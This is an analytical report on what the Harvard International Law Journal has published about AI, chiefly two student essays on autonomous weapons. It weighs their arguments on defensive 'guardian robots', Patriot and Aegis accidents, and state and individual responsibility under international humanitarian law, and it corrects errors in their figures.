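# The Harvard International Law Journal on Autonomous Weapons and Global AI Governance

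## What is the Harvard International Law Journal, and what has it published on AI?

The Harvard International Law Journal (HILJ) is a law review edited and published by students at Harvard Law School. It dates from 1959, comes out in print twice a year and covers all of international law, from trade and investment to human rights and armed conflict. Its web section, HILJ Online, carries shorter pieces. The journal has published very little on artificial intelligence. A search of the archive found one print article, on trade law, and four short online essays. Two of those essays, both written by law students, deal with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

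The journal grew out of a student club. According to the library catalogue Finna, it continues the *Harvard International Law Club Journal*, took its present name with volume 8 in winter 1967 and settled into two issues a year in 1984. The US Supreme Court, the International Court of Justice and dispute panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have all cited its articles, according to a notice for the journal's issue 60(2).

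### How a piece gets in

The Harvard International Law Journal accepts print submissions from professors, practitioners and doctoral candidates, with a limit of 25,000 words including footnotes, although its *For Authors* page only discourages articles above 30,000 words. Authors send a CV and a list of publications with the manuscript. A committee of J.D. and graduate law students reads the submissions, and the executive board, also made up of students, makes the final choice, usually after consulting faculty advisers. Finna lists the journal as peer-reviewed, but this is not peer review in the scientific sense, because the editors describe no step at which outside specialists must approve an article.

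Contributions to HILJ Online are much shorter, typically 500 to 2,500 words. The journal invites them from practitioners, academics and Harvard Law School students, but it has also published students from other universities. Alexander (2023) wrote *Reconciling Automated Weapon Systems with Algorithmic Accountability* as a law student at the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences in India, and Anugrah (2024) wrote *A Defense for Guardian Robots* as an undergraduate at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia. The journal's *Editorial Board for Vol. 67* lists separate executive editors for print, online work and submissions, so different editors probably handle online essays and print articles.

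The Harvard name is therefore almost no guide to how far a reader should trust the online essays, though none of this makes them bad. Someone who sees either essay cited in a footnote under the journal's title could easily mistake it for a long article by a professor that went through months of editing. The editors don't claim this, and both in print and online they attach a notice that the views are the authors' own.

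Scholarship has a modest role in international law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lets judges consult the writings of the most highly qualified experts as a secondary aid in working out what the law is. Whether an article qualifies depends on its writer's expertise, regardless of which journal published it.

### What the archive holds

The search used the journal's print listings, the editors' forewords and HILJ Online. It also used Martinez's (2023) contents list for issue 64(1) and the aggregator X-MOL's feed of HILJ titles from November 2020 to June 2023.

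Coverage is uneven. It excludes print volumes 53 to 60 (about 2012 to 2019), volume 63, parts of several other volumes and some of the online back catalogue. A 2014 article on autonomous weapons, for example, would not appear in the results. The results are most reliable for the last two years.

The one print article on AI is "Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance" by Han-Wei Liu and Ching-Fu Lin, in volume 61, issue 2, of the Harvard International Law Journal. The four online pieces are the two student essays on weapons; Svantesson (2019), in *A Vision for the Future of Private International Law and the Internet*; and María Isabel Ortiz Nuques's "AI-Powered Ocean Protection and Sustainable Trade", part of a joint series with the Georgetown Journal of International Law.

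| Author | Date | Format | Thesis or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svantesson | August 2019 | Online essay | AI could work out which countries' laws apply to a person's online activity, and reconcile the ones that clash |
| Liu and Lin | 2020 | Print article | The WTO should make room for different national approaches to AI and go slowly on uniform rules |
| Alexander | October 2023 | Online essay | States should pair a non-binding declaration on autonomous weapons with binding rules on the algorithms inside them |
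| Anugrah | February 2024 | Online essay | The law should treat purely defensive autonomous weapons separately from lethal ones |
| Ortiz Nuques | May 2024 | Online essay | AI in ocean protection and trade, with the Galápagos Islands as the case |

Liu and Lin wrote the most substantial of these. They examine four areas where AI unsettles trade rules (robot lawyers, automated driving, computer-generated works and automated decision-making) and find that governments regulate each one differently, for reasons rooted in local economics, culture and politics. They therefore argue that the WTO should put less weight on specific, predictable rules and more on adaptable ones. It should also defer more to local values, even though a human-rights approach offers a promising baseline, and encourage experiments among small groups of states. They warn that law may fail to keep pace with the technology,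 and that states with better technology and data will probably dominate, which could open a new divide between North and South.

That advice conflicts somewhat with the two weapons essays, which both call for states to agree on common texts. But the case for local variation is much weaker for weapons. Countries can reasonably differ over how to license a driverless car, while the core rules protecting civilians in war already bind all of them. The warning about power also applies to weapons, since the states with the most advanced military AI have the least to gain from limits on it.

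Svantesson, a law professor at Bond University in Australia, treats AI as a tool for lawyers and barely discusses how to regulate it. His field, private international law, determines which country's courts and laws govern a cross-border dispute. Someone who posts on a social network with friends in 100 countries may be subject to the laws of many of them at once, and no human can read all those laws. He proposes an AI system that would gather the relevant norms and rank them where they conflict. It could forecast legal risk, help lawyers and law reformers and, at its most ambitious, inform or even decide court cases. The essay is not about weapons, but it shows that HILJ Online publishes established scholars as well as students.

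The editors-in-chief's foreword to issue 66(2) of the Harvard International Law Journal, from spring 2025, introduces work on antitrust law, combatant status, the caseload of the International Court of Justice, investor claims over taxation and Pakistan's Supreme Court, but nothing on AI. The journal's *Foreword by the Editors-in-Chief* (2026) for the winter issue introduces no AI article either, and neither does the summer *Foreword by the Editors-in-Chief* (2026).

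Those same three issues include articles on environmental destruction in armed conflict, Rwanda's support for a rebellion in Congo and restrictions on aid to Gaza, so lack of interest in war cannot be the explanation. The editors don't avoid new technology either, since the Harvard International Law Journal printed an article on "geoengineering wars" in March 2025. The nearest earlier titles concern cyber operations: a student note by William Ossoff on political interference in cyberspace, in issue 62(1) of the journal, and a November 2020 piece in the X-MOL feed by Paul Ney on legal reviews of US military cyber operations.

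### The other Harvard journal

Part of the explanation may be that authors send long articles on autonomous weapons to the Harvard National Security Journal, a separate Harvard Law School publication. The two journals have similar names and share a website, and the Harvard National Security Journal has published several of the better-known articles on the subject.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in the journal, Schmitt (2013) replied to *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. He argued that parts of the report's legal analysis rested on unfounded assumptions about the technology. The same year, the journal published *Out of the loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a 51-page article on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict. It later published *The Irony of the Iron Dome* (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg,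 2016), an article on Israel's rocket-defence system, which Anugrah took as his main example eight years later.

More recent work has continued in this direction. *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) examined when a state must answer for errors by military AI. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) prompted a symposium in May 2025. The symposium included essays by Bo (2025) and others, and ended with *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

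A reference to "the Harvard journal" on killer robots, as campaigners call these weapons, will often mean the Harvard National Security Journal rather than HILJ. Citations to the National Security Journal should not be counted as evidence of HILJ's influence. For example, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* has a footnote citing Schmitt's 2013 reply, which appeared in the National Security Journal.

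### The law behind the essays

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties fight an armed conflict and protects people who take no part in it. Three of its rules come up often in arguments about autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and it forbids indiscriminate attacks. Alexander traces it to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and notes that the International Court of Justice has called it "intransgressible". Under proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The size of the enemy's previous attack is irrelevant to this comparison. The rule on precautions, in Article 57 of the same protocol, requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Attackers must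 verify targets, call off an attack when civilians turn out to be at risk, and give warnings where feasible.

Alexander discusses distinction and precautions but not proportionality. The omission is odd because weighing lives against military advantage seems like the hardest of the three tasks to delegate to software.

People often confuse whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. Schmitt notes that a rifle is lawful, although shooting a civilian with it is a crime, while biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related argument that critics misread the rule of distinction when they infer a breach from a machine's poor ability to recognize targets, and that they define autonomous weapons too broadly. This argument narrows the critics' case but does not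 refute it. A system that cannot tell a farmer from a soldier might be lawful on the open sea, where it would not need to make that distinction, but in a city the same defect could make almost any use of it illegal.

Meaningful human control is a proposed requirement that people keep real, informed control over the use of force. Anugrah breaks it into two principles: no weapon should apply force without any human control, and pressing a "fire" button does not amount to meaningful control. It is unsettled how much more is required. The idea also extends beyond the law of war. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) examines autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law and international human rights law together.

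States debate proposals like this in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The CCW body that handles autonomous weapons is called the Group of Governmental Experts, but states do the negotiating.

When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, two sets of rules can apply. One is the law of state responsibility, under which a state answers for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. The state must stop the breach and make reparation, and generally no one has to prove that a particular person meant harm. The Group of Governmental Experts affirmed in 2022 that this also holds for autonomous weapons, according to Verfassungsblog (2024), a website on public law.

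Individual criminal guilt is harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge, and a commander whose weapon mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle may have had neither. Lawyers call this worry a "responsibility gap", though Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, describes it as a gap that autonomous weapons only "ostensibly" produce. State and individual responsibility apply concurrently, so a failed prosecution leaves the claim against the state intact. Neither directly addresses the companies that build the weapons, and the German research institute GIGA says regulatory discussions have largely neglected their liability.

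## Should defensive autonomous weapons be treated differently in law?

Anugrah thinks the law should treat a weapon built only to stop incoming weapons differently from one that targets people. The case for this is good, but it supports a narrower rule than the one he proposes. Iron Dome is relatively unproblematic because it shoots at rockets with nobody aboard, whichever side started the war. Even weapons like this sometimes kill people, because machines and crews mistake aircraft for missiles.

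### The case for "guardian robots"

Anugrah takes Iron Dome, which Israel introduced in 2011, as his model. A radar detects an incoming object and works out its size, speed and type. A control unit, using algorithms and more recently AI, guides interceptors towards it and can give priority to missiles heading for populated areas. The battery fires two interceptors at each target. He classes Britain's DragonFire laser and Israel's Iron Beam with Iron Dome, and suggests the name "guardian robots" to counter the term "killer robots".

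Anugrah's first argument concerns distinction. Critics object that software can't tell a surrendering soldier from a civilian who carries a weapon for protection. Anugrah agrees that current AI can't, but argues that a system aimed only at weapons never has to make that judgement. He also calls autonomous defences essential to IHL, since modern weapons are often too fast for human defenders and every intercepted rocket may spare civilians.

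That last step is too strong. Someone who fires rockets at a city breaks the rule of distinction even if Iron Dome stops them all. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, which Anugrah doesn't mention, would be a better legal basis. It requires parties to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations.

He admits that operators of defensive systems are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's decision to one's own judgement even when the machine is wrong, but he thinks it matters less there. He believes that these systems are dangerous only in an extreme malfunction, that almost all of Iron Dome's failures have been rockets it missed, and that its short range keeps it from becoming lethal.

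He therefore wants separate legal instruments for defensive and lethal systems, and sees non-binding UN texts as a useful step. An international agreement would list the features of a defensive weapon, so that no state could label a lethal weapon as defensive. Apart from Alexander's brief discussion, HILJ seems to have published nothing else on whether autonomous weapons can comply with IHL, so most of the material for testing this argument comes from outside the journal.

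### What the 97% figure measures

Anugrah writes that Israel faces about 3,000 incoming missiles a week and that Iron Dome, with a claimed success rate of 97%, intercepts about 415 a day. That figure is 3,000 × 0.97 ÷ 7, which assumes that Iron Dome fires at every rocket. This assumption is hard to reconcile with his own remark about priorities. If the system engages 30% of the rockets, it intercepts about 125 a day, and 300 a day land without being engaged, presumably on open ground. At two interceptors per target, Israel would then need about 257 interceptors a day, instead of the 857 needed to engage every rocket.

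The inputs are also unreliable. At 3,000 rockets a week, Israel would face 156,000 a year, so that rate can only describe an exceptional burst of fire. The 97% figure comes from a newspaper story about 580 rockets fired over a few days, and a system may do worse under heavier fire.

The legal argument would hold despite all of this, since it works about as well with 125 interceptions as with 415. The bigger problem is that a success rate counts only the targets a system was right to shoot at. In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. By Anugrah's measure, that record is nearly perfect. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory,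 documents that Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against their own side.

### A defensive weapon or a defensive use?

Identical batteries running the same software may guard a hospital or an airfield full of bombers. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find it hard to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons because so much depends on how they are used. They keep the two terms as rough guides, since defensive force is generally easier to justify and a weapon that can't move is more likely to be defensive. Iron Dome fits even that guide poorly because it is so mobile, as Anugrah himself stresses.

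They see stronger reasons for separating weapons that target people from weapons that target objects. Machines are generally better at recognizing a type of vehicle than at judging whether a person is a combatant, and some objects, such as incoming missiles, have nobody inside. But the category of weapons that target objects is still too broad for Anugrah's purposes. It includes weapons that attack tanks, which have crews, and drones that circle for hours looking for enemy radars, which are not defensive.

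Anugrah's best reply is to drop the word "defensive" and define the class as weapons that engage only uncrewed objects flying towards a defended place, which covers his main examples. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons similarly exempts supervised systems from its special senior review if they protect manned sites and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks and don't select people as targets.

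Iron Dome may not need a legal instrument of its own, since no rule of IHL bans it now. If the law mostly regulates how weapons are used, as Schmitt's example of the rifle suggests, a separate instrument would mainly protect Iron Dome from a carelessly worded future ban.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* criticizes overly broad definitions of autonomous weapons. That criticism still applies, because the CCW's expert group has since agreed on a definition that may be too broad. Lundgren and Wood report that the group's 2026 definition of lethal autonomous weapons covers systems that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life, without an operator's intervention. They object that falling debris could be enough to meet it. An interceptor that breaks up a rocket over a town might then count as lethal, and Anugrah's two categories would overlap.

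### Two tests from another body of law

To stop states from relabelling attack weapons as defensive, Anugrah wants the agreement to include a "tit for tat" test, under which a defensive response must match the scale of the initial attack. He rejects the "means-end" test, which judges force by the aim of leaving the attacker unable to strike again, because he thinks it would invite abuse.

Both tests belong to the law on resorting to force, which governs when a state may defend itself and how far it may go. Anugrah derives them from the *Caroline* doctrine on anticipatory self-defence, named after a steamboat that British forces destroyed in US territory in 1837. By contrast, IHL applies to both sides regardless of who started the fighting, and its proportionality rule concerns harm to civilians. Anugrah treats the two kinds of proportionality as one principle and says the tit-for-tat test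 would help uphold IHL.

The mix-up would matter in practice, because the tit-for-tat test would admit a weapon that the agreement ought to exclude. Suppose an autonomous gun fires one shell back at the source of every shell it detects. It passes the test, but it also kills whoever is standing near the enemy gun, so it raises all the problems of telling soldiers from civilians that Anugrah's category is meant to avoid. Shooting down a rocket both matches the attack and helps to stop it, so Iron Dome passes either test, and the tit-for-tat test adds nothing to the case for it.

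Treaty drafters can borrow a concept from anywhere, and Anugrah's limit on the response addresses a real fear. But a rule about permitted targets would address it more directly, without anyone having to measure the previous attack. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, thinks scholars have paid too little attention to how IHL itself might need to change for these weapons. A tit-for-tat rule would be an odd first change, since it leaves out civilian harm.

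### When air defences hit the wrong aircraft

The best-known disaster is a poor example of machine error. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the crew had misread the data from Aegis, the ship's network of radar and computers, and that the captain ordered the launch. In a review included in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data, and that identifying the type of aircraft was a matter for human judgement.

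The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, probably after picking up a transponder signal that may have come from another aircraft. They also reported that it was descending, which investigators could not reconcile with the recorded data. The chairman was not neutral, since he put most of the blame on Iran, but he and Time agree that people made the fatal decisions. A supporter of automation could cite the case, because the machine's data was better than the information the crew acted on.

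Software played a larger part on 22 March 2003, when a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. The system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. In a statement in Hansard (2004), a British minister listed among the causes the system's broad classification criteria and the failure of the transponder that should have identified the Tornado to friendly forces. The criteria were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site.

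People also had a role here. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British Ministry of Defence also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor. FlightGlobal reported that parts of the battery's communications equipment were still in transit, so "autonomous" here meant cut off from other units.

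The second Patriot accident came much closer to a machine firing by itself. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, because they wanted a second look before any shot. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired automatically. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. In his 2007 report, Hawley wrote simply that the aircraft was misclassified as a missile. If the later account is right, neither the crew nor the battery's computer had selected the plane as a target.

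Accidents like these become likely when many friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

Anugrah could reasonably reply that the three people killed in 2003 were military aircrew on the defenders' own side, so neither Patriot accident was an attack on civilians, and that the nine Iraqi missiles caused no coalition deaths. He claims that the benefits of defensive systems outweigh the risks, which may well have been true in 2003. But the Tornado case contradicts his claim that these systems are dangerous only in an extreme malfunction, because the software was applying the criteria its makers had given it. A short range limits where an accident can happen, but an interceptor near an airport could still destroy an airliner.

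### Trust, timers and deception

Hawley names automation bias as one of the causes of the 2003 accidents. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. By 2017 Hawley had concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. Patriot's history is a problem for Anugrah's argument that Iron Dome's success rate is a reason to worry less about errors, because crews are most likely to stop questioning a system that is nearly always right.

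Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that a command investigation linked the US Navy's shooting down of one of its own jets to rushed training and failed equipment.

Anugrah proposes safeguards, mostly under the heading of "reverse engineering". He worries that an enemy could capture a battery and copy it, a fear that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had raised about sending Iron Dome to Ukraine. Self-destruct mechanisms, custom hardware and constantly changing code might help prevent copying, but they would do little against an enemy who feeds the system false signals. Anugrah suggests addressing that threat with close human oversight and a timer that lets a person cancel a shot, though he concedes that a timer falls short of meaningful human control.

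His example of deception is an enemy who disguises human shields as weapons, which seems implausible for a system that detects rockets in flight. A false track near a real aircraft is a more plausible danger, since ordinary radar interference produced one in 2003.

The timer also conflicts with the reason for automating these weapons. Anugrah defends them because they react faster than people can, and Hawley agrees that ballistic missile engagements leave too little time for direct human participation. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot, which in Hawley's view effectively took the system out of the war. The Defense Science Board still recommended more operator control.

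One compromise would be to vary the delay, with none during a rocket barrage over closed airspace and a longer one whenever airliners are flying. The important human decision would then be when to switch modes. An agreement that gave these weapons special treatment would have to specify who makes that decision and what training they need.

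## Who answers for unlawful harm by an autonomous weapon, and what rules were proposed?

The state that used the weapon usually answers for the harm. Alexander argues that no party to the conflict would be liable when a learning weapon misjudges its target and kills civilians, and he proposes two tiers of international rules in response. He has a point about individuals, who will often lack the intent that a war crime requires, but he is mostly wrong about states. The gap in state responsibility comes from an old dispute over honest mistakes and would exist without AI. The archive search found no other HILJ piece on responsibility for harm done by AI.

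### Unpredictable machines and biased ones

Alexander distinguishes automatic systems, which follow rules of the form "if X, then Y", from autonomous weapons, which use machine learning. He thinks automatic systems are not necessarily a worry. He describes machine learning as software that constantly responds to its surroundings and keeps learning, much as ChatGPT does, and concludes that nobody can fully predict what an autonomous weapon will do.

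This contrast is too simple. A Patriot battery applying fixed criteria destroyed a British Tornado in 2003, killing two people. A weapon need not retrain itself during use, just as a chatbot doesn't retrain itself during a conversation. Pacholska explained in 2022 that existing autonomous weapons compare sensor data with a library of human-defined targets, and that weapons able to change their own rules did not yet exist. The more common danger is that a trained system encounters something unlike its training data, which happens often in war.

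Alexander gives three civilian examples to show that learning systems misjudge people. The best known is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He writes that Black offenders were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be classed as a risk (48% against 28%). But he took these figures from the wrong row in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* and swapped the groups. In that source, 48% is the share of white reoffenders whom the program wrongly rated low risk, and 28% is the corresponding share of Black reoffenders.

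| Defendants in Broward County, Florida | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk rating | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk rating | 28% | 48% |
| All defendants with a higher-risk rating | 59% | 35% |
| Of those with a higher-risk rating, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The third row follows from the counts that ProPublica published. Alexander's general point still holds, because the first row supports it. It also holds after a later correction. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the journalists had built their dataset. The error raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

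His health-care example contains a similar error. He says an algorithm sold by Optum recommended extra care for only 17.7% of Black patients, and would have recommended it for 46.5% without the bias. Those percentages are the Black share of the patients selected for extra care. In the third example, error rates reached 35% for darker-skinned women and stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men, but the programs classified people's gender from photographs rather than identifying individuals.

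These civilian cases show that a system can look accurate on average while its mistakes fall on one group, so testers should break down error rates by group. They also show the danger of proxies. Optum's algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that military software may count frequent changes of phone number as one sign that someone is a combatant. But we can't use the civilian figures to estimate how often a particular weapon will err, and they have little relevance to a weapon that looks for radar transmitters.

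Error rates can also be misleading when civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose a weapon observes 100 fighters and 1,900 civilians and classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag 95 fighters and 95 civilians as fighters, so half its targets will be civilians.

A bias that always runs in the same direction is also poor evidence of unpredictability, because the error is predictable. If an army's tests show that its software mistakes farmers for fighters, its officers will find it harder to plead ignorance, which weakens Alexander's claim that nobody would be liable.

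### Operator, commander, manufacturer

Pacholska describes a hypothetical case in which a gun system guards State Alpha's base near the front line in foreign territory. The system can fire at people as well as rockets. Its software looks for people who carry weapons, enter a set perimeter and seem hostile, for example because they ignore warnings or avoid roads. One evening, an enemy group attacks a nearby village. The villagers flee towards the base through dark fields, carrying machetes for protection, and don't respond to its lights and audio warnings. In one version, sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile and the commander approves the shot. In the other, the system fires without human approval.

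In the second version, the operator may have only switched the system on. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that this person has still performed the physical part of the crime, because the user of a weapon directs the attack even if an algorithm picks the target. The mental part, governed by Article 30 of the Rome Statute, is usually missing, because an operator who expected the gun to fire only at fighters did not know it was attacking civilians.

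Alexander is right about that operator, but not all operators. Gaeta suggests that an operator could have the necessary intent if they attack with a system that has already hit the wrong targets. Lawyers also disagree about whether knowingly running a serious risk counts as intent under the Statute. If it doesn't, the International Criminal Court can't prosecute most indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon.

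According to Bo, nobody had been prosecuted as of May 2025 for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She also worries that a court could wrongly punish a gun operator who had barely any control over the gun. Pilots were similarly still blamed for some air accidents as automation took over more of the work of flying.

The commander who chose to place a fully autonomous gun near a village is in a worse position. According to Pacholska, commanders fail to meet the duty of distinction if they use a weapon without being able to foresee that it will engage only lawful targets. A military court in the commander's own country could punish that choice, though she thinks this would be unfair if the weapon had passed its legal review and worked in similar conditions before. The Rome Statute also holds commanders responsible for some crimes they should have known about,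 but only if their forces committed them, and a gun can't commit a crime.

Manufacturers are the best protected from liability. Gaeta doubts that a programmer can normally commit a war crime, because the work is usually done in peacetime and has no link to a particular conflict. One untested idea is to make individuals criminally liable for seriously neglecting the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. The International Criminal Court has no power to try companies. Civil suits face obstacles too. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat.

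### When the state is responsible

Alexander's main legal error is applying Article 30, a rule about individual guilt, to the "parties" to a conflict. A state's responsibility depends on whether the conduct can be attributed to it, whether that conduct breached an obligation, and whether any excuse applies. He partly recognizes this later in the essay, when he asks for a declaration clarifying which breaches trigger state responsibility.

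Unlawful harm is easy to attribute to a state when its regular army uses the weapon. Soldiers are organs of the state, and under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

Bérénice Boutin sees more difficulty here. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, she argues that a breach can be attributed to a state only if human conduct helped cause it. If an operator has real control, the operator's conduct is enough. If a system runs by itself once activated, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it. If an operator nominally approves recommendations that come too fast to check, either the operator's conduct or the decision to deploy may be enough. But with future, highly autonomous systems, the link to any human might be too weak for attribution.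 Lawyers could then treat the machine as an agent of the state, an idea Boutin dislikes because it implies that machines have a kind of legal personality.

Gaeta replies that the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules on state responsibility, deliberately left causation out of attribution. In her view, it matters that the soldiers were performing a function of the state. She also asks why a decision to deploy should be enough for one autonomous system but not for a more autonomous one. Gaeta has the better argument, but the practical difference is small because Boutin also concludes that states face no responsibility gap.

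Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) overlooks that conclusion when it says that Boutin absolves the state in the hardest case. It too rejects causation, but argues that the acts of a fully autonomous system are still hard to attribute because the rules cover only human conduct. It would rely instead on a state's duty to prevent harm, which is a weaker basis because a state can answer that it did its best. Relying on that duty also seems unnecessary, since sending the weapon into battle is human conduct. Pacholska reasons the same way about existing law. She suggests treating the weapon as a state agent, partly to spare the commander, but acknowledges that this would be new law.

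It is harder to hold a state responsible when the violations are committed by an armed group it supports. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, compares two tests for these cases. The International Court of Justice requires the state to have had effective control over the violations themselves, while the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted overall control of the group, such as helping to plan its operations. Zigane prefers the overall control test because opaque software makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a specific violation. However, the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, so a claimant before that court would probably have to prove effective control.

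The real gap is in establishing that Alpha broke the law. When the gun fires by itself, Alpha has plainly not done everything feasible to verify the target, so it has broken the law. But when the sentries confirm the threat and the commander reasonably believes them, Pacholska thinks there may be no breach of the rule of distinction. She cites a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a 2017 ruling of the English High Court, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, all of which read an element of intent into the rule. Gaeta disagrees, and holds that an attack made by honest and reasonable mistake still violates the rule.

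If Pacholska is right, the villagers' families have no claim for a breach, whether or not the sentries used a computer. AI could still widen this gap, because a confident recommendation makes a mistake look more reasonable. Bo cites a report that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds checking each target the Lavender system proposed. It would be troubling if so brief a check were enough to excuse an unlawful attack as an honest mistake.

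A state may plead *force majeure* as an excuse if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to obey the law. The plea fails if the state caused the situation or assumed the risk of it. Pacholska says lawyers usually accept a simple mechanical malfunction, as distinct from a design flaw, as *force majeure*. Albader thinks the plea should always fail for fully autonomous weapons, because a state that deploys one knows it may malfunction or be hacked.

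This argument goes a little too far. Every weapon can malfunction, so the same reasoning would abolish the excuse for ordinary bombs, yet the International Law Commission has accepted that bombs released by an aircraft in distress may qualify for it. Albader also points to the treaty on damage from space objects, which makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight. But states had to agree to that rule expressly, and they have agreed to nothing similar for weapons. Gaeta's more cautious view, that the excuse could rarely succeed, fits the law better.

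Zigane explains that any state may invoke responsibility for breaches of the fundamental rules of IHL, and may respond with lawful measures such as stopping arms exports. Governments are reluctant to do so because of their alliances and the money in the arms trade, so even a clear case may have no consequences.

### How large is the gap without AI?

In 2023, as part of an exchange in the Harvard National Security Journal, Heller argued that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and stays calm, and that machines will eventually comply with IHL better than people. He also pointed out that a soldier who honestly mistakes a car for a tank is not a criminal either. Autonomous weapons therefore raise a special concern only if they leave a larger responsibility gap than human soldiers do.

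Bo answered in the journal's 2025 symposium that the two gaps can't be cleanly compared, because armies increasingly use people and software together, human and software mistakes compound one another, and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She also rejected the idea that the law must tolerate the present gap. That is a fair reply to anyone who finds Heller's comparison reassuring. Still, a shortage of data doesn't make his baseline wrong, and Alexander's essay would be stronger with a baseline.

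### Alexander's two tiers

Tier I of Alexander's proposal is a non-binding declaration. It would permit machine learning in weapons in a way that respects civilian life, set out what states should expect of one another, and clarify when a breach makes a state responsible. Alexander's tiers are separate from the "two-tier approach" in the UN talks, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

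The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy was already close to this. It dates from February 2023, eight months before the essay, which doesn't mention it. Verfassungsblog reports that 57 states had joined by October 2024. Tier I would add most if it settled whether an honest mistake is a breach. Even a non-binding answer would help, since lawyers on both sides now have to piece together states' views from scattered manuals and cases.

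Tier II consists of binding limits on the algorithms, with sanctions for violations. States would adopt the limits alone, in pairs or in larger groups, so the limits would bind only states that chose to adopt them. Alexander wants developers to answer for harmful decisions by their software, which makes sense because manufacturers now face little risk of being held responsible. He doesn't say who would impose the sanctions.

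States would also have to carry out algorithmic impact assessments at several stages of a weapon's life, so that designers consider consequences early and there is a record of their decisions. He bases this proposal on a 2022 bill in the US Congress, which never became law, and the European Union's data protection rules. Civilian rules often exclude military uses. He also cites the Council of Europe's AI convention, then in draft, as a sign of momentum, but the final text has exceptions for national defence and national security.

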